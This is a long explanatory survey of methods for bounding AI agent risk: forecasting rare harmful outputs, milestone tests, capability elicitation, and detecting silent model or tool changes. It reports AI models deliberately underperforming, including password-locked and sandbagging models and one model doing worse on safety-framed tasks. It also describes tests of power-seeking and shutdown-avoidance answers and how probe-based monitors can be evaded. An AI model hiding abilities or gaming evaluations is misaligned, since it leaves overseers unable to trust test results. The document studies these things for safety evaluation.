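where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the line is approximately straight at high scores.

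A straight line has a simple consequence. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the power of ten in the probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose tests put the riskiest query in 100 at $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 at $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by a third again at each step:

| Riskiest query in | Elicitation probability | Source |
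|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If the owner had run each of the 1,000 test queries once, they would almost certainly have seen no harm. Yet according to the forecast, a day with 100,000 queries will probably include one with about a 2% chance of harm.

In the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all trying to obtain instructions for making it. The team made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. The baseline was a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of just the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

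| Quantity forecast | Tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Some of these misses may matter little in practice, because many of the probabilities were tiny. The tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, so it erred on the cautious side more often.

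These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, or of a keyword in it, which a computer can calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. An agent could cause harm through countless sequences of tool calls, and the tools' results come from outside the model, so there is no single text to score. The owner would instead have to run each request many times to estimate the probability of harm.

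Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for each of 10,000 queries. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5, though the probabilities were also higher and so easier to measure. This required at least a million outputs, and an agent run takes much longer than a single answer.

They also ran a test closer to agent behaviour, measuring how 100,000 system prompts affected a model's answers to questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no prompt in the test set had pushed that probability above one half. The questions were multiple choice, and a model's actions may not match its answers.

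Later work tries to make the estimates more precise or reduce the computation they need. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each query more efficiently, then uses extreme value theory to forecast the risk of unseen queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare outputs, and these probabilities could be used as input for the forecasts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that a deliberate search for extreme failures can find them without showing how probable they are, and combines the search with an explicit distribution of prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that the forecasts fit them better. That would make the forecasts more useful, although the agents could still fail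 too often.

A forecast is weaker than a bound because it has no stated confidence. It rests on ten data points and assumes that the line stays straight beyond them. Jones and colleagues tested it on query sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the sample, but a popular model may receive billions of queries. They also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source, though they acknowledge that attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

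### Splitting a task into milestones

Some dangerous tasks are so hard for current agents that testing the whole task would produce only failures. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind split such tasks into milestones. They started the agent from a prepared state at each milestone and had it attempt only that part. In one four-milestone task, two Gemini models each failed all ten unaided attempts at every milestone.

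*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, October 2026) calculates how many attempts in real use such a record covers, if the aim is to show with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task. An attempt is one try at one milestone. The record covers 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

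The first figure takes four steps:

1. Find which success rates fit the record. Let the agent succeed at milestone $i$ with probability $p_i$. Forty failures in a row then have probability $(1-p_1)^{10}(1-p_2)^{10}(1-p_3)^{10}(1-p_4)^{10}$. For 97.5% confidence, we keep every combination of rates that makes this at least 2.5%, or 1/40.
2. Find the worst combination. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is $p_1p_2p_3p_4$, and among the combinations that remain it is largest when the four rates are equal. Then $(1-p)^{40} = 1/40$, which gives $p \approx 0.0881$ and $p^4 \approx 0.0000602$.
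3. Count the opportunities. The agent needs four successes in a row, and the last of them can come at any attempt from the fourth to the $B$th. That makes $B-3$ possible positions, each with probability at most $p^4$, so the chance of finishing is at most $(B-3)p^4$.
4. Set the limit at 1%. Since $0.01/0.0000602 \approx 166$, $B-3$ can be at most 166, and $B$ at most 169.

The bound in step 3 is slightly cautious because it adds the probabilities of events that can overlap. A more exact computer calculation raises the limit to 185.

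If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes no longer have to be consecutive. With the same success rate, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the limit is ten. A halfway checkpoint that saves the first two milestones gives $\binom{B-2}{2}$ ways to place the two successful pairs. The product bound then covers 20 attempts, much closer to 10 than to 169. Many agents save files and notes as they work, so the lower figures will often be more relevant.

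### Are prepared states as easy as real ones?

Forty failed runs of the whole task would show only that the chance of success in one run is below 8.8%. With 40 failures divided among the milestones, the milestone method lowers that limit to 0.006%. It does so by multiplying the four success rates, the same step that caused trouble with the three versions of a program.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues justify the multiplication by assuming that the prepared test states are no harder than the states an agent reaches in use. More exactly, the chance of success at each real attempt must never exceed the chance measured in the test, whatever happened earlier in the run. It isn't enough for this to hold on average.

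Suppose a server's security is switched off on 8.8% of days, and the agent passes all four milestones on those days and fails them all on other days. Testing each milestone separately on randomly chosen days would show an 8.8% success rate for each. Multiplying those rates gives a 0.006% chance of passing all four in a row, but the true chance is 8.8%, because success on every milestone depends on whether security is off.

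Prepared states can also be harder than real ones for simpler reasons. An agent that reaches the third milestone by itself may have notes about the system that the testers' prepared state lacks. It may also learn from a failed attempt or find a route that skips a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier findings that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. Their test doesn't check the assumption, so relying on the figures of 169 and 10 requires other evidence for it. An owner could check it by letting the agent continue from states it reached itself and comparing its success rate with that from the prepared states.

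### When failures come in bursts

Like the milestone calculation, the rule of three fails if a hidden cause links the runs. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain why software failures often cluster in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A car may enter bad weather and make several mistakes in a row, or one failure may corrupt the system's internal state and cause the next. An agent that saves a bad note to its memory, or relies on a tool that has started returning wrong data, could fail in the same way.

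Salako and Zhao describe such a system by two numbers, its overall failure rate and the probability that one failure is followed by another. If the office agent fails in 1% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that 300 runs are all clean is 5%. If nine out of ten failures are followed by another, failures come in bursts of ten on average, with long gaps between them. The overall rate is still 1%, but the chance of 300 clean runs rises to 73%. An owner who assumed independence would claim 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, even though an agent with a 1% rate would usually produce the same clean record.

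One of Salako and Zhao's odder results is that a perfect record can justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. A long clean stretch may be a gap between bursts of failures, while isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster.

An agent that keeps its memory in real use may fail in bursts there, even if its owner resets it between test runs. A burst that ends before anybody notices can do more damage than the same number of scattered failures.

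What an assessor can conclude also depends on what the owner records about each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether a car should intervene. They found that if the log records each failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. An agent's log should therefore record what went wrong in each failed run, so that an assessor can distinguish a needless refusal from a leaked file.

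### When use differs from the tests

A clean record applies only to the kinds of request in the test. Suppose the office agent has 3,000 clean runs on invoice requests, which put an upper limit of 0.1% on its rate of harm, and then 1% of its requests start to concern payroll. In the worst case, every payroll request causes harm, so the limit on the overall rate rises to about 1.1%, and more invoice tests cannot bring it below 1%.

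The owner can prepare for some changes in the requests by testing each kind separately. With ten kinds and 300 clean runs of each, the owner can be 95% confident that the behaviour's rate is below about 1.8% for every kind. This limit is much looser than the 0.1% from pooling all 3,000 runs, but it holds for any mixture of the ten kinds. It doesn't cover an eleventh kind of request, or an attacker who looks for the worst request within one of the ten.

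Evidence from one setting can count towards another if the owner has good reason to think that the new one is no more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a car's record in one city would carry over to a second. With 69 million miles driven without a death in the first city, and the same prior confidence of 90%, the further testing needed was as follows:

| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous | Further miles needed there |
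|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A small doubt about whether the evidence still applies can therefore require more testing than the original claim did. For an agent moving from invoices to payroll, 99% confidence would be hard to justify without tests on payroll requests.

All these methods also assume that the agent behaves the same in use as in the test. If its behaviour changes afterwards, no finite test can guarantee what it will do. Even if every test run is clean, the agent may have abilities that the testers failed to bring out.

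## Can an agent do more than its tests have shown?

The office agent may complete thousands of runs without trying to break into the payroll server. Those runs are evidence that it rarely tries on ordinary requests, but they are little evidence about whether an attempt would succeed, because nobody asked it to try. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. To find out what a system can do, testers use elicitation, a deliberate effort to get it to show its full ability.

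### Average and best performance

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does well on representative inputs for the task. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt makes it do well. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the ability. If the task is translating French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

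The difference can be written as an average and a maximum. Let $q(r)$ be the probability that the agent succeeds at the harmful task when it receives request $r$, let $D(r)$ be the share of ordinary requests that are $r$, and let $R$ be the set of all reasonable requests. Then

$$\sum_{r \in R} D(r)\,q(r) \;\le\; \max_{r \in R} q(r).$$

Typical runs estimate an agent's average success rate across requests, but its ability depends on the highest success rate any request can produce. If one request in a million reliably leads to a break-in and the others never do, the average is about one in a million and the maximum is close to 1. Trying more requests can raise the best result found so far, but it can't rule out that an untried request would do better.

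Even the stated purpose of a task can affect the result. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models did worse on tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks without that framing.

### Early estimates of the gains

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed ways to improve a finished model: tools, prompts, scaffolding (an early word for much of the harness), choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. To compare gains on different tests, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If enhancing a model trained with compute $C$ makes it perform as well as an unenhanced model trained with $C'$, the compute-equivalent gain is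 $C'/C$.

For example, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools outperformed GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Most of the enhancements improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other teams' papers and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. More recent experiments measure the gains directly.

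### Better prompts and repeated attempts

In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), Kim, Seo and colleagues asked a small open model to predict the criminal charges in 100 legal cases. The original prompt included solved examples. An improved version used the same pool of examples but retrieved the information relevant to each case. With the model unchanged, the success rate on a single attempt rose by 25 percentage points.

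The gain almost disappeared when the model had 64 attempts at each case. It solved 53 cases at least once with the original prompt and 56 with the improved prompt, so the improved prompt mostly made the model succeed more often on cases it could already solve. With the improved prompt, the model gained seven cases but lost four. A tester should therefore combine the successes from every prompt, which in this experiment gives 60 cases.

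The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the expected share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in $k$ tries. If its success rate on task $x$ is $p(x)$ and the tries are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1-(1-p(x))^k\right].$$

An agent that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 96% chance in 64. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build software, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks (37.9%) on its first attempt and 18 (62.1%) within three.

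Retries help only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 security repairs. The leading agents' single-attempt scores were within three points, but Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% of the tasks at least once and GPT-6 Astra 72.8%. Claude solved 66 tasks on some attempts but not others, compared with 44 for GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6 Astra had less to gain from retries. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), agents that failed a security task usually failed it again because they tended to make similar mistakes. Feedback on the first run raised success on these tasks by 5–7 percentage points.

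### Larger computing budgets

An agent may also fail because it runs out of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the scores at the usual budget with those at the larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
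|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The HealthBench budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect, which is good evidence of a plateau under that set-up. The small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are weaker evidence because their budgets less than doubled. The FrontierMath figure comes from just 12 problems. Gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models.

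The models could also submit several answers in one run, so some of the extra tokens went to more attempts. Counting the best submission instead of the first raised scores by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, the gain was 9.3 points when the model received no feedback and 25.2 when it learned whether each answer was right. An intruder often gets that kind of feedback automatically, because trying a stolen password shows whether it works.

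The token budget matters especially in hacking tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model has an 80% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which is unlikely to deter an attacker.

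Testers should therefore record how each failed run ended. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the token limit in 19% of its failed runs on a set of security exercises, and another in about 81%. Hitting the limit doesn't prove that more tokens would have helped, but a tester can raise the limit to find out. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) did this for two tasks, doubling the output limit without telling the agent. Successes rose from 1 of 8 runs to 4 of 4.

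### New tools and harnesses

A harness can make a task impossible for a model that is otherwise able to do it. Kim and colleagues tested a small model on questions that require facts from more than one page. One question depended on who had produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched for the question again instead of the film, and never reached the producer's page in 128 runs. With a revised harness that searched for the film, the same model reached the page in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122.

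By the rule of three, 128 straight failures put the success rate below about 2.3%. That limit applied only to the original harness, and the success rate with the revised harness was 95%.

This was an extreme case. Across the hard questions, the original harness solved 70.7% at least once in 128 attempts, and the two revised harnesses solved 70.7–73.2%. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) shows a larger difference on command-line tasks, where one model scored 0.241 with a simple loop and 0.380 with OpenCode, a ready-made coding harness.

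In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 70.8% of command-line tasks with its original harness, and a search produced ten new harnesses, none of which did better. The paper concludes that the model had little room to improve. This may be right, but ten candidates from one search method are weak evidence that no better harness exists.

### Further training

Training can bring out abilities that changing the harness does not. *WHALE* (2026) compared training with a search for better harnesses, starting from the same model. On mathematics, the model reached 15.42% with training and 0.42% with the harness search. On a document-search task, the harness search alone raised retrieval accuracy from 26.88% to 60.61%, while training helped only modestly. A tester who tries just one of these methods could miss most of the possible gain.

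The results of training can also be hard to interpret, because training can teach a new ability as well as reveal an existing one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training. The amount of training needed is a clue, since a few examples may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has. The distinction matters less if the concern is an attacker who can train the model, because that attacker can use a newly taught ability too.

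### Models trained to hide an ability

To test elicitation itself, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training a strong model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password, on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of faulty code.

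When the task required a long answer, fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

Poor examples from a weaker model were much less effective, and usually left the locked model well below its true level however many it received. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers, needs no examples, but the model must get some answers right. It recovered most of the performance in programming but did worse in mathematics, because the model being imitated was so bad at the subject that the locked model produced few correct answers to reward. Both weaknesses are most serious for abilities beyond those of human experts, since nobody could write good examples.

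Later work made the hidden abilities harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and another team tried to identify those two. Without training the models, the second team spent up to 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five correctly. Varying the prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities, but training on one correct example of the task restored full performance in both models that hid them.

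The same training sometimes improved the three honest models too, so a jump in performance does not prove that a model was hiding anything. Training on examples from tasks where the models were not holding back had little effect, and Greenblatt and colleagues had seen a similar pattern. A tester therefore needs good examples of the ability being tested. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that reinforcement learning could fail to bring out abilities in models trained to hold back, while fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered them.

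In all three studies, the researchers created the hidden behaviour themselves. Abilities hidden for other reasons may be easier or harder to recover.

### Can testers ever claim that an agent is unable?

Some developers argue that strong elicitation can support a claim that an agent cannot do something. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the effort a motivated bad actor would make as its standard. Davidson and colleagues add a safety buffer, so that precautions begin below the level of ability considered dangerous. If an agent fails at even much easier versions of a task after determined elicitation, modestly better elicitation is unlikely to make it dangerous.

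The buffer has to be larger than the gains that testers have left out. Suppose that breaking into the payroll server would take a skilled person eight hours, and that tests with 2.5 million tokens put the agent's time horizon at two hours, which leaves a fourfold buffer. AISI estimates that for the best models, raising the budget to 50 million tokens lengthens the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A gain that large would exceed the buffer without any change to the model.

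The opposing argument is that no amount of testing can show that the elicitation was as strong as possible. DeepMind's paper acknowledges that a model's performance can always be improved in some way, so elicitation has no clear stopping point. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves, within a formal model, that a system with an ability can behave exactly like one without it. Anyone who concludes from behaviour alone that a system lacks an ability must therefore assume that the system is cooperating.

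Testing can't establish that nobody could ever get the agent to do something, but that doesn't make a hidden ability likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous ability exists. Strong elicitation can still support the narrower claim that people with stated skills, money and access are unlikely to get the agent to succeed, which is enough for many decisions. An owner who needs a true upper bound on what the agent can do still has to rely on a barrier.

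### Evidence about a particular agent

For the office agent, testers could build copies of the payroll server with defences ranging from very weak to realistic, and then look for four kinds of evidence:

1. Success has stopped rising as the budget grows, and the failed runs mostly end before the limit. If the curve is still rising, the score is only a lower bound.
2. Different prompts and harnesses, built by people who were trying to make the agent succeed, all fail at about the same level of difficulty.
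3. Fine-tuning on good examples of break-ins, in a sandbox, produces little improvement. A large jump after one or two examples would suggest that the ability was already there.
4. The same testers can recover an ability that somebody else has hidden in a copy of the model. If they miss it, their failure to find a dangerous ability means little.

The last two require access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, so an owner who rents a model may have to ask its developer for the results.

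How far the testers need to go depends on who might try to misuse the agent. A user of the office agent can reword a request and try again, but normally can't raise the token limit, replace the harness or retrain the model. Those changes would create a different agent with its own possible envelope, as would some of the skills and memories an agent saves for itself. If the owner plans to make such changes, the tests should include them. If the model's weights are public, an outsider can make all of these changes to a separate copy, where the owner's limits don't apply.

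## How can a change in a model or tool be detected?

If the office agent's model or one of its tools changes the day after a test, the test's 3,000 clean runs may no longer be good evidence about the agent, and the owner may not know about the change.

### Announced and silent changes

Providers announce some changes by releasing a new model under a new name and saying when the old one will be withdrawn, so the owner can plan for the switch. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a change silent if it affects behaviour and the provider doesn't publicly link it to a named version and a date. The model's weights may stay the same, because a provider can also alter a hidden system prompt, a safety filter, the numerical precision of the weights, or the rules that route requests to different machines.

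In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew the update within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the model kept the same name throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they had.

A tool can change in three ways, and each takes a different check to detect. Its description can change, which affects when the model calls it. Its destination can change, so that a different server receives the calls. Its behaviour can also change while the description and destination stay the same.

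### What a pinned version fixes

Providers usually offer two kinds of model name. An alias points to whichever version the provider currently recommends. For example, DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. A snapshot name identifies a fixed version, often by date, and the model behind it should stay the same. An owner who chooses a snapshot has pinned the version.

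Abraham and Bucknall checked what nine model providers disclose:

| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned names | 9 |
| Publishes release notes | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents behaviour changes to existing versions | 3 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested for safety | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model they reach is the one tested | 0 |

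The paper's text also gives the fourth figure as "four of nine". One researcher did the scoring and a second checked the evidence. The zero means that customers have to trust providers not to swap their models, not that providers do swap them. Verification is possible in principle, at least for the model files. Replicate, one of seven hosting companies in the study, identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from the deployment's contents that changes when the contents change.

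OpenAI's older interface returns a code meant to identify the system behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months in 2026, always with the same prompt and settings. Even the steadiest pinned snapshot returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared on only 18.8% of its answers. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers, so many of the differences may come from hardware or software that hardly affects the answers. An owner who treated every new code as a new model would get alarms constantly, so it is more useful to check the answers themselves for changes.

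### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some providers return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to the likeliest next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them in a very cheap detector:

1. Send the prompt "x" once an hour and ask for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the 5–20 most likely tokens.
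2. Average each token's log probability over 24 requests, and again over the next 24. If a token is missing from an answer, use the lowest value in that answer.
3. Calculate the average size of the change across all $n$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s two averages.

4. Raise an alarm if $S$ is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model.

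Averaging is necessary because the values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, in part because a server processes each request alongside other people's. The alarm rule is strict, since an $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities have typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

In the laboratory, the team compared five open models with 290 altered versions of them. They used a more sensitive test, which repeatedly shuffles the two sets of answers together to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. A changed model got a higher score than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, and the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. The live monitoring is less sensitive, and its stricter rule probably misses many small changes.

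The team monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Thirty-four of these affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered no alarms.

Nobody knows how many of the 37 alarms were false. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply. The other two said they couldn't share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly.

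Hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

### Tracking near-ties

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's ordinary output. The method looks for border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to start the response.

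Suppose the two leading tokens' scores differ by $d$. At temperature $T$, the model chooses the leading one with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}.$$

At $T = 0.001$, two tokens with tied scores each appear half the time. If a tiny change in the model moves the scores apart by 0.01, the leading token appears 99.995% of the time. If the scores had already differed by 1, the same change would have no visible effect. The team proves more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become extremely easy to detect on tied inputs and almost impossible to detect on others.

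Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and fluctuations on the server make near-ties behave like them. The method has three stages:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Choose five of these border inputs and send each 50 times to record how often each answer appears.
3. At each later check, send each input three times and compare the shares of the answers with the recorded ones.

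The simplest rule would raise an alarm whenever an answer appears or disappears. With only three repeats, this would cause many false alarms, because an input with two equally likely answers gives the same answer all three times 25% of the time. For live monitoring, the team instead averaged the difference in shares over all the inputs. They counted a change only if this average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. This rule filters out brief fluctuations, but an owner would learn of a change at least four days late.

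The team searched 131 endpoints for border inputs and found at least one on 78% of them. Earlier, they had monitored a separate set of 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, and eight changed. The host's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the host redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, or $0.52 at the average price of the monitored endpoints.

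Border inputs for one model are rarely border inputs for another, so after a change the owner may have to find new ones.

### Comparing answers to fixed prompts

Stability Monitor, from Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, uses the same prompts for every model:

1. Collect a baseline of 800 short answers to a fixed set of prompts, and turn each answer into a vector with an embedding model.
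2. Every few hours, collect another 800.
3. For each prompt, measure how far the new answers lie from the baseline answers, allowing for the spread within each set. Add up the results for all the prompts.
4. Shuffle the old and new answers together to see how often chance alone produces a total this large.
5. Combine this result with those of the earlier checks. If the accumulated evidence passes a threshold, record a change and make the latest answers the new baseline.

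The fifth step addresses the false alarms that accumulate when a test is repeated. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would raise a false alarm about once every 20 hours. The monitor uses e-values, which are scores that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. If that holds for each new score regardless of the earlier ones, the chance that their running product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. This guarantee may not apply here, because an unusual baseline would distort every later comparison. The paper doesn't give the threshold or a measured false-alarm rate.

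Accumulating evidence also helps detect small changes. When the team lowered a test model's temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, the monitor took 18 rounds to detect it. It detected the other four kinds of change, such as a new version or lower numerical precision, in the round after the change.

| | Log probabilities | Near-ties | Fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per check | 1 | 15 | 800 |
| Special access needed | Log probabilities | None | None |
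| Preparation for each model | None | Find border inputs | None |
| Protection against false alarms | Large, unusual jump | Change lasts four days | Accumulated evidence |

### What counts as the same model

Detectors can disagree because they compare different things. *AgentProv* (2026) checks which tools a model chooses. It accepted seven of nine endpoints as matching the advertised model, while a method that compares the text of answers accepted one and a third method accepted two. One Gemma model's text differed from the reference copy's, but its tool choices did not. Tool choices are probably the better guide for an office agent's owner, since they determine what the agent does, but a change in wording can still matter in an email.

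A provider could also cheat by recognising a prompt as distinctive as "x" and sending it to the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that no set of probes can defeat a provider that has tuned its system against those probes. The alternative is attestation, in which secure hardware signs each answer with proof of the weights and settings that produced it. Attestation needs the provider's cooperation and equipment that isn't yet in place at commercial scale. Contracts are another obstacle, because six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as doing so.

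### Tools that change under the same name

Most MCP servers come from outside developers, who can list them in a public registry. In September 2026, Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, published a census of the whole registry, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one:

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
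|---|---|
| Any change in description, software packages or web address | 51.1% |
| Silent change: new meaning or destination under the same identifiers | 40.6% |
| Moved to a different host | 4.2% |

Most of the silent changes are rewritten descriptions. The census counts every rewrite, even a corrected typo, so 40.6% is an upper limit on the share of servers whose descriptions changed in meaning. The 4.2% of servers (370) that moved are more worrying, because an agent that connects under the old name may send its data to a different machine, and the protocol doesn't notify the owner. Kraishan thinks most of these moves are routine, but neither the registry nor the agent can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

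Both percentages leave out servers with only one version. As shares of the whole registry, they would be about 17% and 1.7%. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the registry for 89 days and found that about three quarters of the entries never changed and only 11.9% changed within 30 days. The two studies are compatible, because Kraishan looked only at servers that had published updates, over a period of up to 11 months. Bharti also found that 5% of servers made 61% of the recorded changes.

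Neither study had access to tool definitions, the most important part of a tool. A definition consists of the name, input format and full description that the server sends to the agent. The registry has no field for definitions, and none of the 72,606 records contains one. The registry's own description is a summary of at most 100 characters. A developer can therefore change a definition on a remote server without updating the registry.

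The owner can fill this gap by saving the definitions and the host's address when approving a tool, and having the harness compare their hashes at each connection. This catches any change in the wording or address, but not in what the tool does.

### Probing a tool again

Detecting changed behaviour requires calling the tool. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a trusted tool's answers to up to 512 valid inputs when the owner approves the tool. Later, the system sends a secret random selection of the same inputs and compares the new answers with the recorded ones, ignoring details that should vary, such as timestamps. If the answers differ too much, it refuses the tool.

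The team also repeated a set of recorded calls to 59 tools on 16 public servers over 11 weeks. They counted a tool as changed only if its answers varied more than they had on the first day:

| Time since the first calls | Tools changed | Which tools |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 4 of 59 | Three from a weather server; one that recommends Amazon documentation |
| 22 days to 11 weeks | 7 of 59 | The same four, and three that changed after reinstallation |

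The weather tools' answers were supposed to change, since forecasts differ from day to day. The documentation tool is a better example of drift. Its answers moved steadily away from the originals and reached the maximum distance on the team's scale by day 55, although its version number never changed. The online service behind the tool probably caused the change.

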